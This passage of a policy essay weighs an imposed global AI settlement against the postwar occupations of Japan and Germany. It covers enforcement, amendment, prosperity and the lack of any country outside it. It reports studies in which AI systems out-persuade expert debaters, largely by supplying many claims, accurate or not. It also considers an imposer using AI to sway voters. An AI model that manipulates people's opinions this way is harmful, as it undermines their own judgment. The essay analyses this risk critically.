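Occupying Japan and Germany took money, administrators and soldiers whose families were waiting for them to return, so the Allies had practical reasons to stop. Those reasons would be weaker if AI systems did the monitoring, because they could watch chips and data centres much more cheaply and without keeping people away from home.

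The enforcer's work might also never be finished. Japan and Germany stopped being military threats soon after their defeat, but the knowledge of how to build a dangerous AI system would remain. As training methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability, so an enforcer would have to watch more and smaller sites. Even the High Representative's office in Bosnia has a list of conditions for closing, but nobody has written such a list for AI.

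Forethought notes that a dominant project could give power back by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but that would be the project's choice. Publishing the models would also give everyone the abilities that the settlement was supposed to restrict. A better substitute for the imposer's departure would be to transfer enforcement to a joint body that the imposer could not overrule. This would be closer to what happened in West Germany, where the Allies gave up their powers in stages but kept their troops there.

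### A text that can be amended

Forethought recommends an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a certain number of years. Its example is Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites. An American company had a majority of the votes under Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964, but lost it under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973.

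This is a better precedent for a planned handover than either postwar constitution, because the leading power agreed to a review in advance and then accepted less control. But the United States needed the other members, since satellite links are of little use without other countries to connect to. A project with superintelligence might no longer need anyone else by the time its review was due. Promised reviews in both Japan and Iraq led to no changes.

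Binding the imposer also makes a settlement harder to amend. If AI systems enforce a rule so firmly that the strongest country cannot remove it, other countries probably cannot remove it either. West Germany's Basic Law made only a few principles permanent and allowed the rest to be amended. An AI settlement could similarly make a ban on conquest permanent but let a broad majority of countries change the limits on AI training.

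That majority would be hard to define. Forethought wants fixed voting shares because AI might allow very rapid population growth, including of digital citizens, and a country could otherwise gain power by multiplying its voters. It accepts that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate.

Japan's governments could also adapt by reinterpreting Article 9 without amending it. Under an AI settlement, an enforcer who believed that a single mistake could be catastrophic would be unlikely to let each country decide what counted as a dangerous system.

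### Visible prosperity

If AI works as its developers hope, prosperity is the condition most likely to hold. According to the plan for middle powers, people in those countries could become very rich in absolute terms even if the United States grew far richer.

The source of people's income would matter. West Germans earned theirs in their own firms and factories, so the country gained bargaining power as its economy grew. People who lived on payments from whoever controlled the AI would become richer without gaining such power, and they could lose the payments if they objected to the rules.

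The plan also describes a more hopeful possibility. AI has to be combined with factories, skilled people and established suppliers, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies competed on price, much of the gain could go to the countries that used the technology. Prosperity would then help people accept a settlement without making them dependent on the imposer.

Prosperity could also hide what people thought of the rules. The recessions of 1967 and the 1970s helped to show that West Germans valued their political order for more than growth. If an imposer could keep incomes rising, there would never be a downturn to show whether people valued its rules for other reasons.

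### AI persuasion and the test of acceptance

People's acceptance of a political order is good evidence of its legitimacy only if they can hear the arguments against it and weigh them for themselves. AI could weaken that evidence without censoring anyone.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who helped choose the topics, spent hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

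The AI systems moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than the debaters. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with humans, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking with canvassers raised it by about 7, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

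The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

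When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. A typical conversation had lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. The experiments therefore suggest that an imposer could influence a vote held soon after a campaign, but they do not show that it could create lasting loyalty. A person who used an AI assistant every day would have thousands of conversations with it, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

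Opponents of a settlement could use AI too, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion might help small groups against richer ones. But they warn that the companies that build the systems can decide which positions the systems argue for. Under an imposed settlement, the party that builds the AI might also be the one imposing the settlement.

Japanese opinion deserves to be taken seriously largely because the governing party could not turn the public against Article 9. If those in power could use AI to argue with each voter separately, and more persuasively than any human opponent, a large majority for their rules would be much weaker evidence that the rules were good. A fairer test would require AI systems from suppliers that the imposer did not control, and a long gap between the last campaign and the vote.

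### A settlement with no country outside it

East Germans could compare their constitution with West Germany's, and many moved there once the border opened. Under a worldwide AI settlement, people who thought the rules too strict could not see how a country that had chosen different rules had fared. They also could not leave, so their government would not have to worry about losing them, and nobody could measure discontent by counting departures.

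Mistakes in a worldwide AI settlement would affect everyone at once, and they would be harder to detect because researchers would have no other case to compare it with. The plan for middle powers recommends keeping several centres of power, partly because a political failure in a single dominant country would be a global failure. It adds that countries may need to try different political and legal systems to learn how to govern a world with AGI.

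A narrow settlement would preserve some of these comparisons. If it only limited the training of the most powerful systems, countries could still differ in their taxes, rights and use of the AI that remained legal. But they could not compare answers to the question the settlement had decided, which is whether the limit was necessary. If no disaster followed, supporters would credit the limit and critics would say there had never been any danger.

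Exempting one country for comparison might defeat the settlement's purpose, since a single uncontrolled AI system there could harm people everywhere. That risk is also the main argument for making the settlement worldwide.

### The case for a narrow and temporary settlement

A defender of imposition can accept most of these objections and reply that billions of people would need years to agree on a settlement, and an AI disaster could come first. If governments do nothing, the outcome may be a war, an accident, or rule without safeguards by whichever project builds AGI first, rather than a freely chosen settlement.

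A defender of an imposed AI settlement would copy what worked after 1945. The settlement would cover only the most dangerous systems and would expire on a set date unless a wider group of countries renewed it. Outside inspectors and rival states would keep the means to stop the imposer, and control would pass to institutions in which the people affected could vote. West Germany had something like each of these safeguards. The Allies mostly set conditions and left the drafting to Germans, the three Western occupying governments checked one another, and the powers they had reserved for themselves ended in stages.

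This reply depends on the danger being so great and so close that bargaining would come too late. Someone other than the imposer would have to make that judgment, whereas in February 1946 SCAP decided for itself that it could not wait for the Far Eastern Commission. Unlike the claim that expected acceptance permits imposition, the reply does not depend on predicting that people will be grateful.

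A defender of an imposed settlement also has to show that agreement has failed. They could cite the weakness of the accord and the US-China dialogue as evidence that consent produces too little. But Trump rejected global rules in Shenzhen. The United States is probably the country best placed to impose a settlement, and it could hardly claim that agreement was impossible if its own refusal was a main obstacle.

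An end date is useful only if somebody can enforce it. The Western Allies gave up their powers over West Germany, whose help they wanted, but a power imposing an AI settlement could reach its deadline stronger than it began and still claim that the danger was urgent. Other countries would need a means of pressure that it could not replace or disable, such as control over essential chip-making equipment. Anyone defending such a settlement has to explain how those countries would keep that control while AI made the imposing power more self-sufficient.

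The settlement would also have to stay narrow during enforcement. Checking that nobody is training a forbidden system could mean inspecting data centres, tracking chip sales and perhaps monitoring private research. The enforcer would learn a great deal about everyone else and could find reasons to regulate more. In Germany the Allies began with three general conditions, but less than a year later they were arguing about which offices should collect the turnover tax.
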